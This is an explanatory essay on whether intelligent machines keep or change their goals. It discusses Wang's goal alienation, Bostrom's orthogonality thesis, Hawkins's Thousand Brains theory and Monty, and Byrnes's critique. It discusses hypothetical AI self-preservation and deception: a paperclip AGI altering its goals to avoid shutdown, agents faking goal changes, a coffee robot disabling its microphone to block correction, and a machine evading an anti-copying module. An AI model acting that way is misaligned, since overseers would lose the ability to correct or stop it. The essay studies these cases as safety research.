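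One reader who commented on the dialogue used Wang's comparison with children to argue that, if he is right, building an AGI sounds irresponsible. People are bad at educating children, the reader said, and an AGI would lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most people's behaviour predictable. Another reader replied that most children grow up to be average people, not film villains, and someone else asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. Wang's own account makes the comparison look optimistic, because parents start with a child whose innate drives resemble their own, while he says that designers can implant any goals.

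### Does goal preservation need an explicit final goal?

Bostrom's argument requires only an agent that judges possible futures by what it cares about now and can foresee what would change its goals. For example, a mother who has never put her values into words would refuse a drug that would make her indifferent to her children. NARS does not store a final goal in a separate place, and Wang's course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, stress that it has no utility function given in advance. Neither fact is enough to dismiss the argument.

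NARS could reach the same conclusion by its ordinary rules. If it believed that dropping a goal makes the goal less likely to be achieved, it could derive the goal of not dropping it. But this derived goal would have to compete with the others for time and could itself become alienated. In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang makes a similar point about Stephen Omohundro's claim that AI systems with almost any goals will try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Wang agrees that systems are very likely to derive such goals, but says that a system with many goals need not pursue any of them at all costs.

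A more serious problem for Bostrom's argument is that alienation usually happens without a decision. The agent he describes considers a change to its goals and has a reason to prevent it, but the greenhouse system never considered whether to keep pursuing warmth without tomatoes. A system can have good reason to prevent its goals from drifting and still not notice that they have drifted.

Even so, "inevitable" is too strong if it means that goals must drift far. Wang considers two designs, one that proves every derived goal consistent with its parent and one that lets derived goals develop independently. A system between these could, for example, spend a tenth of its time checking whether its most important goals still serve their original purposes. Hahm and his co-authors note that users can keep NARS from losing its goals by re-entering them occasionally. AIKR rules out a guarantee that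 goals will stay the same, but it doesn't determine how fast they change, and a system with more resources could check more often.

NARS has an overall objective that stays the same throughout the system's life, but it is closer to a designer's standard for how NARS should divide its time than to a final goal in Bostrom's sense. *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes this objective as achieving all the system's tasks as much as possible, with more weight on those of higher priority. The objective doesn't specify any particular goal, so it could stay the same while every specific goal in the system's memory changed. The design also has four built-in measures of the system's condition (satisfaction, alertness, busyness and well-being), which act as "innate goals" but compete with the other goals and never become a "supergoal".

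### Does alienation change final goals?

Muehlhauser assumed that adaptation changes only instrumental goals. Wang classifies goals as original or derived by where they came from, while Bostrom classifies them as final or instrumental by why an agent pursues them now. A derived goal can therefore be final, as when someone takes up the piano to please a parent and later plays for love of it. If alienation works in machines as Wang thinks it works in people, it creates new final goals. It can also push out old ones, because NARS constantly removes low-priority goals, including original ones.

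The greenhouse is a less clear case. By definition, the desire-value of warmth estimates how far warmth leads to the system's desired state. Taken literally, this means that warmth was an instrumental goal all along, and that a system heating an empty greenhouse is making a mistake based on old evidence. But the desired state is only a summary of the system's current goals, and warmth is now one of them. If no other goal in its memory bears on warmth, the heating is not a mistake by the system's own standards, though the gardener can still call it one. In practice the system would probably have other goals that bear on warmth, such as saving fuel, and these would count against the heating in the same way as the lettuces did.

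Whether a derived goal can be revised depends on how much of its original motivation remains in the system. If the reasons for the goal are still in memory, new evidence can show that the goal no longer serves them. If those reasons are gone, the goal is final in practice, even though it was derived from other goals.

### Changing a final goal on purpose

In Wang's systems, alienation is an accidental result of limited memory. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe agents that knowingly change an explicit final goal. Miller and his coauthors accept that an agent will usually keep the goal it has, because it judges any new goal by the current one. An agent that cares only about paperclips, for example, will judge a new goal by how many paperclips it would produce. The exceptions arise when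 other agents can observe an agent's goal and treat the agent differently because of it.

In their opening story, programmers worry that a paperclip-making AGI will turn them into paperclips, and consider switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably realise this. It therefore changes its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, expecting to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

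Miller and colleagues argue that a machine sometimes has to change its goal, because keeping the old one and behaving as if it had changed would not be enough. If a villain can scan an agent's mind and threatens to destroy everything it values unless its goal changes, changing the goal is the best action by the standard of the old goal. Because the agent chooses by its old goal, they expect it to fake the change if it can get away with it.

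A series of such changes can leave an agent with a goal it would never have chosen at the start. Suppose a paperclip maximizer allies itself with a thumbtack maximizer, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. They then meet a powerful third agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the gain in thumbtacks outweighs the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip maximizer now wants to get rid of paperclips, though it approved each change according to the goal it had at the time. It could have protected itself by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that was worse by its original goal, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

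These examples are stories and simple games, not a formal model of how advanced agents would behave, and they depend on how well agents can read one another's goals. Miller and colleagues claim only that the examples count against a strong orthogonality thesis, on which more or less any final goal is compatible with more or less any level of intelligence in any given environment. The examples don't count against a weak thesis, on which each combination is possible in some environment. An AGI far more powerful than everything around it would not need to please anyone and could keep its original goal.

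### What remains of the orthogonality thesis

Wang supports the claim that an intelligent system can start with any goal, and he reaches it from a definition of intelligence very different from Bostrom's. He gives no reason why a better adapter should begin with better goals. His account is also compatible with Bostrom's original thesis, which concerns only which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not how long they last. If the same design can develop very different goals after different experiences, many combinations also remain possible later.

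Wang's theory undermines the assumption that an intelligent system will keep the final goal it starts with. Bostrom supports that assumption with his argument about goal preservation, which is separate from the orthogonality thesis. The argument is weaker for a system that works under tight resource limits and loses track of why it has its goals than for one with plenty of resources and a clear view of its goals.

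Alienation has no built-in direction towards the good, so it gives little support to critics who hope that intelligence will lead machines towards benevolent goals. However, Wang accepts that systems with very different original goals are likely to derive the goals of protecting themselves and acquiring resources. If derived goals can become ends in themselves, many of these systems could end up with safety and resources as final goals, even though their designers never gave them those goals. Wang doesn't think anyone can stop such goals from forming, so his remedy, for people as well as machines, is to stop them from becoming dominant.

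## Hawkins's account of the neocortex as a predicting model

Wang treats prediction as one part of adaptation, but Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot before he took up brain research, makes it the measure of intelligence. *On Intelligence* (2004) proposes judging a system by how well it remembers and predicts patterns in the world. *A Thousand Brains* (2021) keeps prediction central, but its account of how the neocortex predicts is about objects and the movements people and animals use to explore them, where the earlier theory was mainly about sequences.

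### From sequences to objects

In the 2004 theory, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns, retrieves them when it receives something similar, and keeps them in a form that doesn't depend on exact details. Recognizing a tune uses all three abilities. A listener who hears four notes from the middle of a familiar song can predict the fifth, even if the singer has started in an unusual key.

*Palmistry*, a critical 2004 review of the book, called this kind of retrieval a "hobbled version" of existing machine-learning methods that infer the probable causes of an input. It added that the sequence-predicting programs of the time failed on natural language, where a word may have to agree with another word much earlier in the sentence. Language models have since learned to handle such agreement, so this objection is weaker now. Hawkins himself later moved towards probabilistic models. *Towards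 a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes a hierarchy of units, each of which detects inputs that occur together and learns which combinations tend to follow which. The paper uses this hierarchy to model a visual illusion in which people see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn.

Sequences are less useful for predicting touch or sight, because the next sensation depends on which way the finger or eye moves. The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ*, written by the group that now develops Hawkins's theory, cites this as a reason to think the neocortex combines sensation with movement. According to the theory, this happens in the cortical column, a small unit of tissue that runs through the depth of the neocortex. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed that mammalian intelligence comes from many copies of this unit. *The Generalist Brain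 Module* (2025) describes Hawkins's theory as an attempt to give the column a function.

Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui (2017), in *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World*, proposed that each column learns predictive models of complete objects, although it receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina. To do this, a column has to track where its patch is on the object, so it needs a reference frame. This is a set of coordinates fixed to the object, so that the handle of a mug keeps the same coordinates when someone turns the mug. Many columns learn models of the same object, which explains the title of Hawkins's 2021 book, *A Thousand Brains*.

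### A finger on a mug

Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and one fingertip touches something smooth and gently curved. It could be the side of a mug, a soup can or a bottle, and the finger could be at many places on each. The column that receives input from the fingertip therefore starts with a long list of possible objects, positions and orientations.

When the finger slides up three centimetres, the column shifts its estimated location by the same distance for each possibility on the list. It then predicts whatever its model has stored at the new location. One possibility puts the finger at the rim of a mug, and another puts it on the wall of a bottle. The finger meets a rim, which supports the mug over the bottle. The soup can also has a rim, but with a lid behind it. A few more movements rule out the can and settle which way the mug's handle points.

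Suppose the rim has a chip that is not in the column's model. The column predicts smooth china, but the finger feels a rough edge. The column may have misidentified the object or the finger's location on it, or its model of the mug may be out of date. If every other touch still fits the mug, the model needs correcting. The column stores the rough edge at that location and will predict it the next time the finger gets there.

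Recognizing an object by touch is faster with more fingers. A finger on a rim could be touching a mug or a bowl, and a finger on a looped handle could be touching a mug or a pair of scissors. Only the mug fits both. In Hawkins's account, columns exchange this partial evidence by "voting". Voting has to take account of where the fingers are, because a mug with its rim under one finger can have its handle only in certain places. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024), the project's white paper, also uses the example of one finger on the rim and another on the handle.

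### Evidence and disputes

The evidence for the theory is suggestive but mostly indirect, and none of it shows that a single column contains a model of an object such as a mug. Columns have similar circuits in different parts of the neocortex, which makes it plausible that they all do the same kind of work. Columns in apparently every region, including those usually regarded as sensory, also send connections to motor areas, as one would expect if each column dealt with movement as well as sensation. Grid cells, neurons in an older part of the brain called the entorhinal cortex, track where an animal is in its surroundings. In *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells in the Neocortex*, Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues (2019) cited recent evidence that similar cells may exist in the neocortex, and proposed that every column has them.

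The claim that every column models whole objects is the most contentious. Experiments in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the neocortex to process what the eyes see, often find cells that respond to simple features such as edges. The Thousand Brains Project replies that these cells supply a column's input, and that another layer of the same column represents something larger. It says it doesn't know what the "whole objects" in that area would be, though it expects them to be much more complex than an edge. Until the theory specifies them, experimenters will struggle to look for them.

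Neuroscientists have also found map-like representations of abstract properties in and around the hippocampus, which is central to memory. A sceptic could therefore argue that the brain makes these maps there and not in cortical columns. The Thousand Brains Project replies that both may make them, and that columns learn more slowly, so their maps are harder to detect. If so, failing to find maps in the columns would be only weak evidence against the theory.

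Rajesh Rao, in *A Sensory-Motor Theory of the Neocortex based on Active Predictive Coding*, agrees with Hawkins that every area of the neocortex handles both sensation and action and that the whole learns to predict the results of actions. He puts more weight on hierarchy, with higher areas holding more abstract representations that cover longer times and larger spaces, and directing the activity of lower areas. *The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) extends Hawkins's account to the long-range connections between regions. The two theories therefore differ more on how much a single column can do without a hierarchy than on whether one exists.

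Other researchers accept parts of the theory but find it incomplete. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* (2021) suggests that the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, could reconcile the columns' overlapping models, but calls the whole topic unsettled. In *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit*, Bennett (2020) pointed out that leading theories, including the one Hawkins developed with George, had not explained working memory, precise timing between columns or the effect of attention on perception.

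### Monty

The Thousand Brains Project has built a program based on the theory and named it Monty, after Mountcastle. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) published the first measurements of its abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems*. Monty had to identify 77 common household objects, such as mugs, forks and boxes, and determine their orientation, in a simulator with one object present at a time.

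Monty has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A sensor module covers a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, with colour and depth, and reports the location and orientation of the surface at the centre of the patch. A learning module represents a cortical column. During training, the researchers show it each object in 14 orientations and give it the object's identity and orientation each time. As the sensor moves, the learning module stores a set of points, each with a location on the object, the orientation of the surface there and features such as colour.

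To recognize an object, a learning module keeps thousands of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, an orientation and a location on the object, with a running score for the evidence. After every movement it updates the location in each hypothesis and compares the new observation with the points stored nearby. A good match raises the score, and a mismatch in surface orientation lowers it. A mismatch in colour never lowers the score, because the designers wanted shape to count for more, so the module can still recognize a heart that is blue. The module stops when its best hypothesis leads all the others by a fixed margin. If none does after 500 steps, it gives the best one it has.

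| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orientations seen in training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensor's readings | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new orientations and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Random guessing would get 1.3 per cent right. Voting also worked as the theory predicts. With more sensors and learning modules, Monty needed fewer steps to reach an answer, while its accuracy stayed about the same.

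Leadholm and colleagues also compared Monty with vision transformers, a widely used type of image-recognition network, after restricting Monty's movements to make the comparison fairer. When each had seen one view of every object, Monty identified about 50 per cent correctly, against about 30 per cent for a transformer with no earlier training. A transformer already trained on 14 million images matched Monty at naming the objects but was worse at judging their orientation. When the systems learned the objects one after another, Monty lost little of what it had learned, while the transformer overwrote its earlier learning.

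The team tested its own system on a task that suits it. Monty's designers built in the assumption that the world consists of solid shapes in three-dimensional space, whereas the transformer has to learn this from examples. Monty also compares each observation with every object it has learned, so recognition takes more computation as the number of objects grows. The results show that the method can work but not that the neocortex uses it, because the designers left out grid cells and most other neural detail to keep the program easy to understand.

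The experiments did not test the step where an error corrects the model, which is the most distinctive part of the mug example. In Monty's recognition phase, a failed match only lowers the score of a hypothesis. The Thousand Brains Project says the vast majority of learning in its approach comes from predicting the world without rewards or labels. However, the 2025 experiments used labels, and the team left learning without labels to later work.

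### How Monty chooses where to move

Some of Monty's movements do not use its models of objects. A camera-like sensor moves at random over the visible surface and turns back when it slips off the edge. A finger-like sensor follows strong curves, such as the rim of a mug, because its designers programmed it to.

Other movements do use the models, and Monty guides these with goal states. A goal state is a target location and orientation for the sensor. Each learning module contains a goal-state generator that proposes these targets, and the motor system moves the sensor to them. The generator looks for the place where a single observation would best separate the two leading hypotheses.

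Suppose that these are an upright mug and an upright soup can, both 8 centimetres wide and 10 centimetres tall, and that the mug has a handle that sticks out 3 centimetres. The module lays the two models over each other, lined up at the place where it estimates the sensor to be. For every point on the leading candidate it calculates the distance to the nearest point on the rival, and it chooses the point where that distance is greatest:

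goal point = the point x on the leading object that maximizes (distance from x to the nearest point on the rival)

If the mug is the leading hypothesis, points on its side lie almost exactly on the side of the can, so the sensor goes to the outer edge of the handle, which is 3 centimetres from the can. If the can is the leading hypothesis, the sensor goes to the middle of the lid, which is 4 centimetres from the mug's rim. The same method can distinguish two orientations of one object.

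When several modules propose goal states, the motor system follows the one with the highest confidence. Confidence is the score of the module's best hypothesis divided by the number of observations the module has received. The simulated sensor then jumps straight to the proposed position, which a real robot arm could not do.

Leadholm and colleagues found that adding goal states to the curve-following rule helped only a little. Accuracy rose from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent, or three more correct answers out of 385 (77 objects in five orientations each), and the median number of steps fell from 30 to 28. The curve-following rule already did well, and the team expects deliberate movements to matter more on harder tasks.

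The project's developers want to use goal states for more than looking. The planning page *Decompose Goals into Subgoals & Communicate* describes a hypothetical module that models dinner tables and receives the goal state "set for eating". If the fork is in the wrong place, this module passes a goal state to the module that models forks, which passes one to the hand. Monty cannot do this yet. *Implement Switching Between Learning and Inference-Focused Policies* says that, as of January 2026, Monty could not even switch flexibly between moving to learn an object and moving to recognize one.

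### Where the goal is

A goal state in Monty is instrumental. The sensor moves to the handle because that helps to identify the object, and once the module has reached an answer, the handle is no longer useful. The researchers set the standard of identifying objects quickly and correctly, and they built it into the rule that chooses the movements.

In Hawkins's theory, prediction error is the training objective. Once a sensation arrives, the error measures how wrong a column's prediction was, but it does not determine which sensation to seek next. The column can predict what the finger would feel anywhere it might go. A person who wants to identify the object should move to where the leading candidates differ. Someone who wants to learn its shape should move to a part not yet touched, and someone who is thirsty should lift the mug by its handle. All three could make the same predictions from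 the same model of the mug.

The project's plans have the same gap. If one module gets its goal state from another, and that one from a third, something has to start the chain. In the white paper, the chain starts with an innate requirement, and the example given is making coffee. Hawkins assigns such requirements to the older parts of the brain and concludes that a machine built on the neocortex alone would be safe.

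## The argument that a neocortex without an old brain has no goals

Hawkins divides the brain into the neocortex and the old brain, his name for everything else. The old brain keeps the body running and produces hunger, fear and the other drives. From this division he concludes that intelligent machines will not threaten humanity by pursuing goals of their own. His argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and in people the neocortex does this learning.
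2. Drives and emotions come from the old brain.
3. Engineers can copy the way the neocortex learns without copying the old brain.
4. An intelligent machine will therefore want nothing unless its builders put a motive into it, and people can use it as they use a map.

A street map has no goals, and it is equally useful to an ambulance driver and a burglar. Hawkins thinks the neocortex has no goals of its own either. In his example, a person's old brain makes them hungry, and their neocortex recalls two places where there was food before, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. The neocortex represents both the tigers and the river neutrally. The old brain associates tigers with danger and releases chemicals that turn the neocortex away from the route across the field. Without an old brain, the person's neocortex would still represent both routes, but the person would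 have no reason to take either.

In a 2021 interview on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, Jeff Hawkins applied this argument to the wish to survive. He said evolution built that wish into both people and hummingbirds, so it does not come from intelligence. He had no doubt that a machine could have a deep model of the world and not care whether anyone switched it off.

He thinks a complete system would need a physical or virtual body, some goals and some safeguards as well as an artificial neocortex. He imagines a very smart car that learns its owner's habits. The car would never decide to do something else instead of driving, but its makers would have to tell it what matters in driving. They could also add safeguards, as they already do with brakes that override the driver when a crash is imminent.

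The conclusion also assumes that motives have no other source. If a machine could acquire new goals by learning, or by working on a task from a user, it might have motives that nobody put there. Hawkins defends the assumption by comparing the machine to a computer. A computer's makers cannot predict what software people will run on it, but no software can add a register, a small storage unit, to the processor. The comparison works for the neocortex's learning method, which stays the same whatever it learns. But a goal acquired through experience would be more like the software, which Hawkins agrees is unpredictable.

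### The risks Hawkins accepts, and his debate with Harris

Hawkins calls AI a dangerous technology and says he is "totally worried" about it. People could apply it without understanding the consequences, or use it to do harm on purpose. He is most afraid of self-replication, which can be deadly without intelligence, as in a virus engineered by terrorists. *Reverse engineering the neural cortex* (2014), a blog post about one of his conference appearances, had already reported his warning that self-replication is dangerous. He wants society to regulate machines that could copy themselves, though he doubts that anyone will build a fully self-replicating factory in the next hundred years. His book *A Thousand Brains* has one chapter on the existential risks of machine intelligence and another on those of human intelligence.

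He rejects the idea that a machine would decide by itself to ignore people and do what it thought best. In July 2021 he defended his position against the writer Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Harris's podcast that covered the alignment problem, the distinction between reason and emotion, and the difference between bad outcomes and existential risk.

*Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's account of the debate, reports that Harris worried mainly about speed and complexity. He argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers would not understand their inner workings, and that there would be countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins answered that the machines would have only the equivalent of a neocortex. He thought people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse it with the way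 humans have treated animals and one another. He agreed that engineers could put bad things into a machine, as they could make bad cars, but said that "we don't do that".

The listener objected, with good reason, that this answer relies on norms, which can break down. If, as Hawkins concludes, machines will have no motives unless someone installs them, their safety depends on what builders choose to install and how well they do it.

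Hawkins told Fridman that Harris had been arguing from intuition, while he himself was describing something he understood and was building. A designer's knowledge of a mechanism is better evidence than intuition, but only for the parts the designer understands. In 2014 Hawkins had said that reverse-engineering the neocortex would take less than five years, and in 2021 he still thought that building a working version would take a few years at best. Fridman also raised the problem that engineers understood the early recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, but did not foresee what those systems would do to society once millions of people used them.

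ChatGPT did not change Hawkins's mind. Sima interviewed him about it in *AI will not destroy humanity* and took the title from Hawkins's view.

### Is the neocortex free of motives?

Hawkins claimed that an isolated neocortex creates no goals but did not fully argue for it, according to a 2023 paper in the journal *AI and Ethics*. The paper argues for the claim on the grounds that emotions originate outside the neocortex and that the neocortex needs emotions to create and reach goals.

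The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp identified seven basic emotions, including fear, rage and play, that researchers can reliably produce by stimulating areas deep in the brain. All mammals share them, although their neocortices differ greatly. Panksepp also found that young rats still play after surgeons have removed their neocortex.

The paper describes its evidence that goals need emotions as only indirect. It relies partly on patients of the neurologist Antonio Damasio whose emotions were much weaker after brain damage. Their intellects were largely intact, but they made disastrous decisions or could not decide at all, which suggests that reasoning alone is not enough to decide what to do. However, the damage in Damasio's best-known cases was to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is part of the neocortex. On Hawkins's account the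 neocortex only makes models, yet these patients lost much of their ability to weigh what mattered to them when part of it was damaged.

Other evidence also links the neocortex to motivation and shows that, in an intact brain, it processes value as well as facts. In the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the neocortex, some neurons fire according to how much an animal values the food or drink on offer. Cell groups deep in the brain also send dopamine, noradrenaline and other chemicals to wide areas of the neocortex, where they affect attention, arousal and learning.

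A defender of Hawkins can reply that these values come from outside, and that the neocortex only stores and compares them. If so, cutting its connections to the rest of the brain would remove the motives. It would also remove signals that help determine what the neocortex learns, so an isolated neocortex might learn much less well. Nobody has seen a neocortex work without the rest of a brain, and engineers who copy one will probably have to replace some of the functions of the other parts.

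The paper uses thought experiments about virtual reality to show that emotions create goals. In one, someone on a virtual roller coaster intends to finish the ride, but begins to feel sick and takes off the goggles. This is a reasonable illustration of a feeling creating a goal, but it does not show that goals cannot arise without feelings. For that, the paper relies on Hawkins's claim that the neocortex's models are like maps, which is the claim it set out to support. Even a complete argument about people would not settle the matter for machines, because a programmer can make a chess program steer towards winning without giving it anything like an emotion.

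### Choosing what to explore

Unlike a printed map, a neocortex has to make its own maps by moving around, so it needs a way to choose where to go.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher on AGI safety, gives the example of a machine wandering in a forest. It could build better models of insects, dirt, clouds or the scattering of light, or ignore its surroundings and work on a mathematical problem. Any of these might improve its predictions, so, as with the finger on the mug, prediction alone does not determine which one it chooses.

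The 2023 paper deals with this by giving its proposed machines, which it calls tool AIs, the permanent goals of learning about the world and answering users' questions. The machinery for these goals would be inside the tool but outside its artificial neocortex. Developers would program in a form of curiosity, using a detector that counts how often the tool has had each kind of experience. They would also have to measure the tool's progress so that it did not get stuck on something it could not learn.

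Suppose a household robot can watch a garden fountain or practise with a cupboard latch. It mispredicts the fountain's splashes 50 per cent of the time, however long it watches. With the latch, it is wrong 40 per cent of the time at first and 10 per cent after an hour. If its designers make it seek out whatever it predicts worst, it will stay at the fountain for ever. If they make it seek out whatever it is learning to predict fastest, it will choose the latch and move on once it has mastered it. The robot starts with the same models in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule its designers chose.

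Curiosity of this kind is a modest motive and gives little reason for alarm by itself. But it means a machine that learns by exploring cannot be as inert as a map. Hawkins partly accepts this, granting that one could argue an artificial neocortex would do nothing useful without some motivation.

The paper also admits that tool AIs may learn "unintentional" goals from their human teachers, and that testing may not reveal all of them. It recommends close supervision, regular tests with malicious questions and deliberately introduced faults, and human supervision of any action based on a tool's answers. These precautions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that the tool's neocortex generates no goals. Yoshua Bengio later proposed a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would also explain and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

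### When a user supplies the goal

Hawkins expects people to give intelligent machines goals. He writes that nobody would want to send robotic construction workers to Mars and find them lying around in the sunlight. He therefore has to show that a machine will not develop dangerous instrumental goals while pursuing the goal its user gave it.

He argues that a dangerous mismatch of goals would require two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept its first request and ignore all later ones, and it would have to control enough of the world's resources to stop people from intervening. He asks why anyone would design a machine that ignored later requests.

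Byrnes replies that nobody would need to design it. He uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee. Its owner decides to have tea instead and walks over to say so. The robot predicts that if it hears the new request, its goal will change and the coffee will never arrive. Because it still judges plans by whether they lead to coffee, it turns off its microphone instead of listening. This is a small-scale case of Bostrom's argument that agents have reason to preserve their final goals.

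The example depends on a robot that cares only about coffee and can predict what its owner will say. Byrnes agrees that builders should choose a better goal, such as fetching coffee unless told otherwise. He and Hawkins disagree about how hard it would be to build in such a goal. Hawkins compares this to adding safety features to a car, whereas Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to put a complicated goal precisely into a machine that learns its own concepts.

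Hawkins's comparison with a map works better for machines that only give advice. A navigation program that lists the turns to a hotel gives the driver instrumental goals, which the driver can reject. A program that drives the car could use the same map, but it pursues those goals itself, and the passenger may not learn about a bad one until the car has turned. A Mars construction robot would have to work like the second program, because radio signals take minutes to reach Mars and nobody on Earth could approve every step.

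The claim that machines could not gain control of enough resources is a separate reason for optimism, and the division between neocortex and old brain does not support it. The claim concerns how much power people will give to machines, and it would be just as relevant to machines with human emotions.

### Byrnes's learning part and steering part

Byrnes is a sympathetic critic of Hawkins, who first interested him in the idea that neuroscience might lead to AGI. Byrnes's March 2021 review of *A Thousand Brains* accepts much of the book's account of the brain. He lists the review with many other pieces on the subject in *My work on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) safety*.

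Byrnes thinks Hawkins drew the boundary between the old and new brain in the wrong place. The neocortex is not really new, because birds and reptiles have a closely related structure. He therefore divides the brain by whether a part learns from scratch during an animal's life. The learning part includes the neocortex, the hippocampus, the amygdala and parts of several other structures. The steering part includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supply innate reactions. The learning part suggests plans, and the steering part in effect marks them as good or bad.

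An engineer would have to write the steering part of a machine, and Byrnes expects it to be fairly simple. If it needed a sophisticated understanding of the world, it would be another intelligent system that needed its own motives. But a simple steering part would have trouble judging the plans of a clever learning part. A robot building a Mars colony might need an oxygen machine, which needs a gear, which needs a lubricant, and the steering part would have no concept of a lubricant.

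Byrnes suggests that value could spread backwards through the plan. At first, the steering part gives a high value only to the colony. When the learning part learns that an oxygen machine would help create the colony, the system stores a high value for its concept of an oxygen machine. The gear and then the lubricant acquire value in the same way. The robot can now prefer a plan to find lubricant over one to polish rocks, although nobody programmed in a value for either. Byrnes thinks the human brain works in a similar way.

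This can go wrong in two ways. The steering rule may poorly capture what the designers wanted. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company, evaluates its plans by the share price, and eventually learns to hack the stock exchange. Or the stored values may differ from the values the steering rule would assign to the actual results. Byrnes's example is Hawkins, whose book has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain. Hawkins approves of this in people, but he doesn't seem to expect it in machines with a similar structure.

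In his series of articles on brain-like AGI, Byrnes writes that when he first had a smartphone, he took it out because he wanted to check Twitter, but later he found himself reaching for it without knowing why. He thinks the brain does not distinguish deeply between final and instrumental preferences, so a means can become something a person wants directly. This resembles Wang's goal alienation, but Byrnes explains it by how the brain assigns credit for rewards.

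The series also bears on Hawkins's claim that drives come from the old brain. People can only like or want things they have some concept of, and they learn most of their concepts. No innate circuit contains the idea of football or a Mars colony. The steering part may supply the drive, but the concepts in the world model determine what the person wants. A better world model therefore increases the number of possible goals, though it would produce none without a steering signal.

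Byrnes once favoured building systems that only learn to predict and have no rewards, but he has become less enthusiastic. He doubts people will be content with such systems, because people want robots that do things, and he doubts the systems would be capable enough. To solve a hard problem, a person has to choose which thoughts to pursue and when to abandon them, and Byrnes thinks reward plays a central part in those choices. Predictive accuracy cannot replace reward completely, because some predictions make themselves true. If a system controls an arm, either "I will move my arm" or "I will keep my arm still" could be accurate.

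Byrnes holds this view tentatively and accepts that rewards may not be necessary. If they aren't, a pure modelling system might be both very capable and as passive as Hawkins says. If Byrnes is right, builders will have to include a steering part to get a highly capable machine, and the machine's safety will depend on how well they choose that part.

The Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* describes two kinds of AGI. A controlled AGI would have a steering part designed to give it goals chosen by its makers. A social-instinct AGI would have something like the innate reactions behind human sympathy and guilt. Byrnes takes the second kind seriously and suggests that designers could leave out jealousy and strengthen sympathy, but nobody yet knows how to write the code for human social instincts. He wants researchers to work this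 out before anyone finishes an artificial neocortex, just as Enrico Fermi worked out how to control a nuclear reactor before building the first one.

He also does not think that safeguards like a car's automatic brakes would be enough. He would support adding a module that stops a machine from copying its code. But if the machine had a reason to copy itself, it would look for a way around the module, and it would be far more intelligent than the module. Car designers do not face this problem because a car does not try to defeat its brakes.

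### What Hawkins concedes to the orthogonality thesis

Hawkins's argument works only if a good model of the world does not imply any particular motive, an assumption very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. He says that the old brain would use the neocortex's models for its own purposes, whether aggressive or benevolent. He goes a little further than Bostrom by holding that a highly intelligent system could lack any final goal.

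He therefore agrees with Bostrom about the relationship between intelligence and goals, although he told Harris that people who fear an existential threat do not understand intelligence. Besides the orthogonality thesis, that fear depends on people giving powerful machines goals, on people specifying some of those goals badly, and on the machines finding dangerous ways to achieve them. Hawkins accepts that useful machines will have goals but disputes the other two points, which depend on how well engineers can specify goals and how much power they give machines.

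His premises also remove one possible reason for optimism, that intelligence might make a machine care about people. He told Fridman that people love one another and care for their children because evolution made them that way, not because they are smart. By the same reasoning, a machine without an old brain would have no ambition to rule anyone, but it would also have no concern for people who might get hurt while it carried out its instructions.

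## Compression as a measure of intelligence and the Hutter Prize

Hawkins judges intelligence by prediction but gives no unit for measuring it. Data compression provides one, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. Marcus Hutter started a prize contest based on this idea in 2006. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney argued in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (2006) that an ideal compressor of human text could pass Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

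### How predictions shorten a file

Suppose a program reads a message one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, it gives a probability to everything that might come next. If it gave probability p to the symbol that does come, storing that symbol takes about

cost in bits = −log₂ p

A symbol predicted with certainty takes no bits to encode, one given a probability of a half takes one bit, and one given a quarter takes two. Tommy He (2026) points out in *tufazip* that doubling the probability always saves one bit.

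Arithmetic coding comes very close to these code lengths by turning the whole message into a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose every symbol is "yes" or "no", and the predictor always gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The encoder assigns the numbers from 0 to 0.9 to "yes" and the rest to "no". If the first symbol is "yes", the encoder keeps that part and divides it in the same proportions. A second "yes" leaves 0 to 0.81, and a "no" after that leaves 0.729 to 0.81. Any number in this interval, such as 0.77, can stand for "yes, yes, no". The decoder runs the same predictor and makes the same divisions, so it can recover the symbols. The first is "yes" because 0.77 is below 0.9, the second is "yes" because it is below 0.81, and the third is "no" because it is above 0.729.

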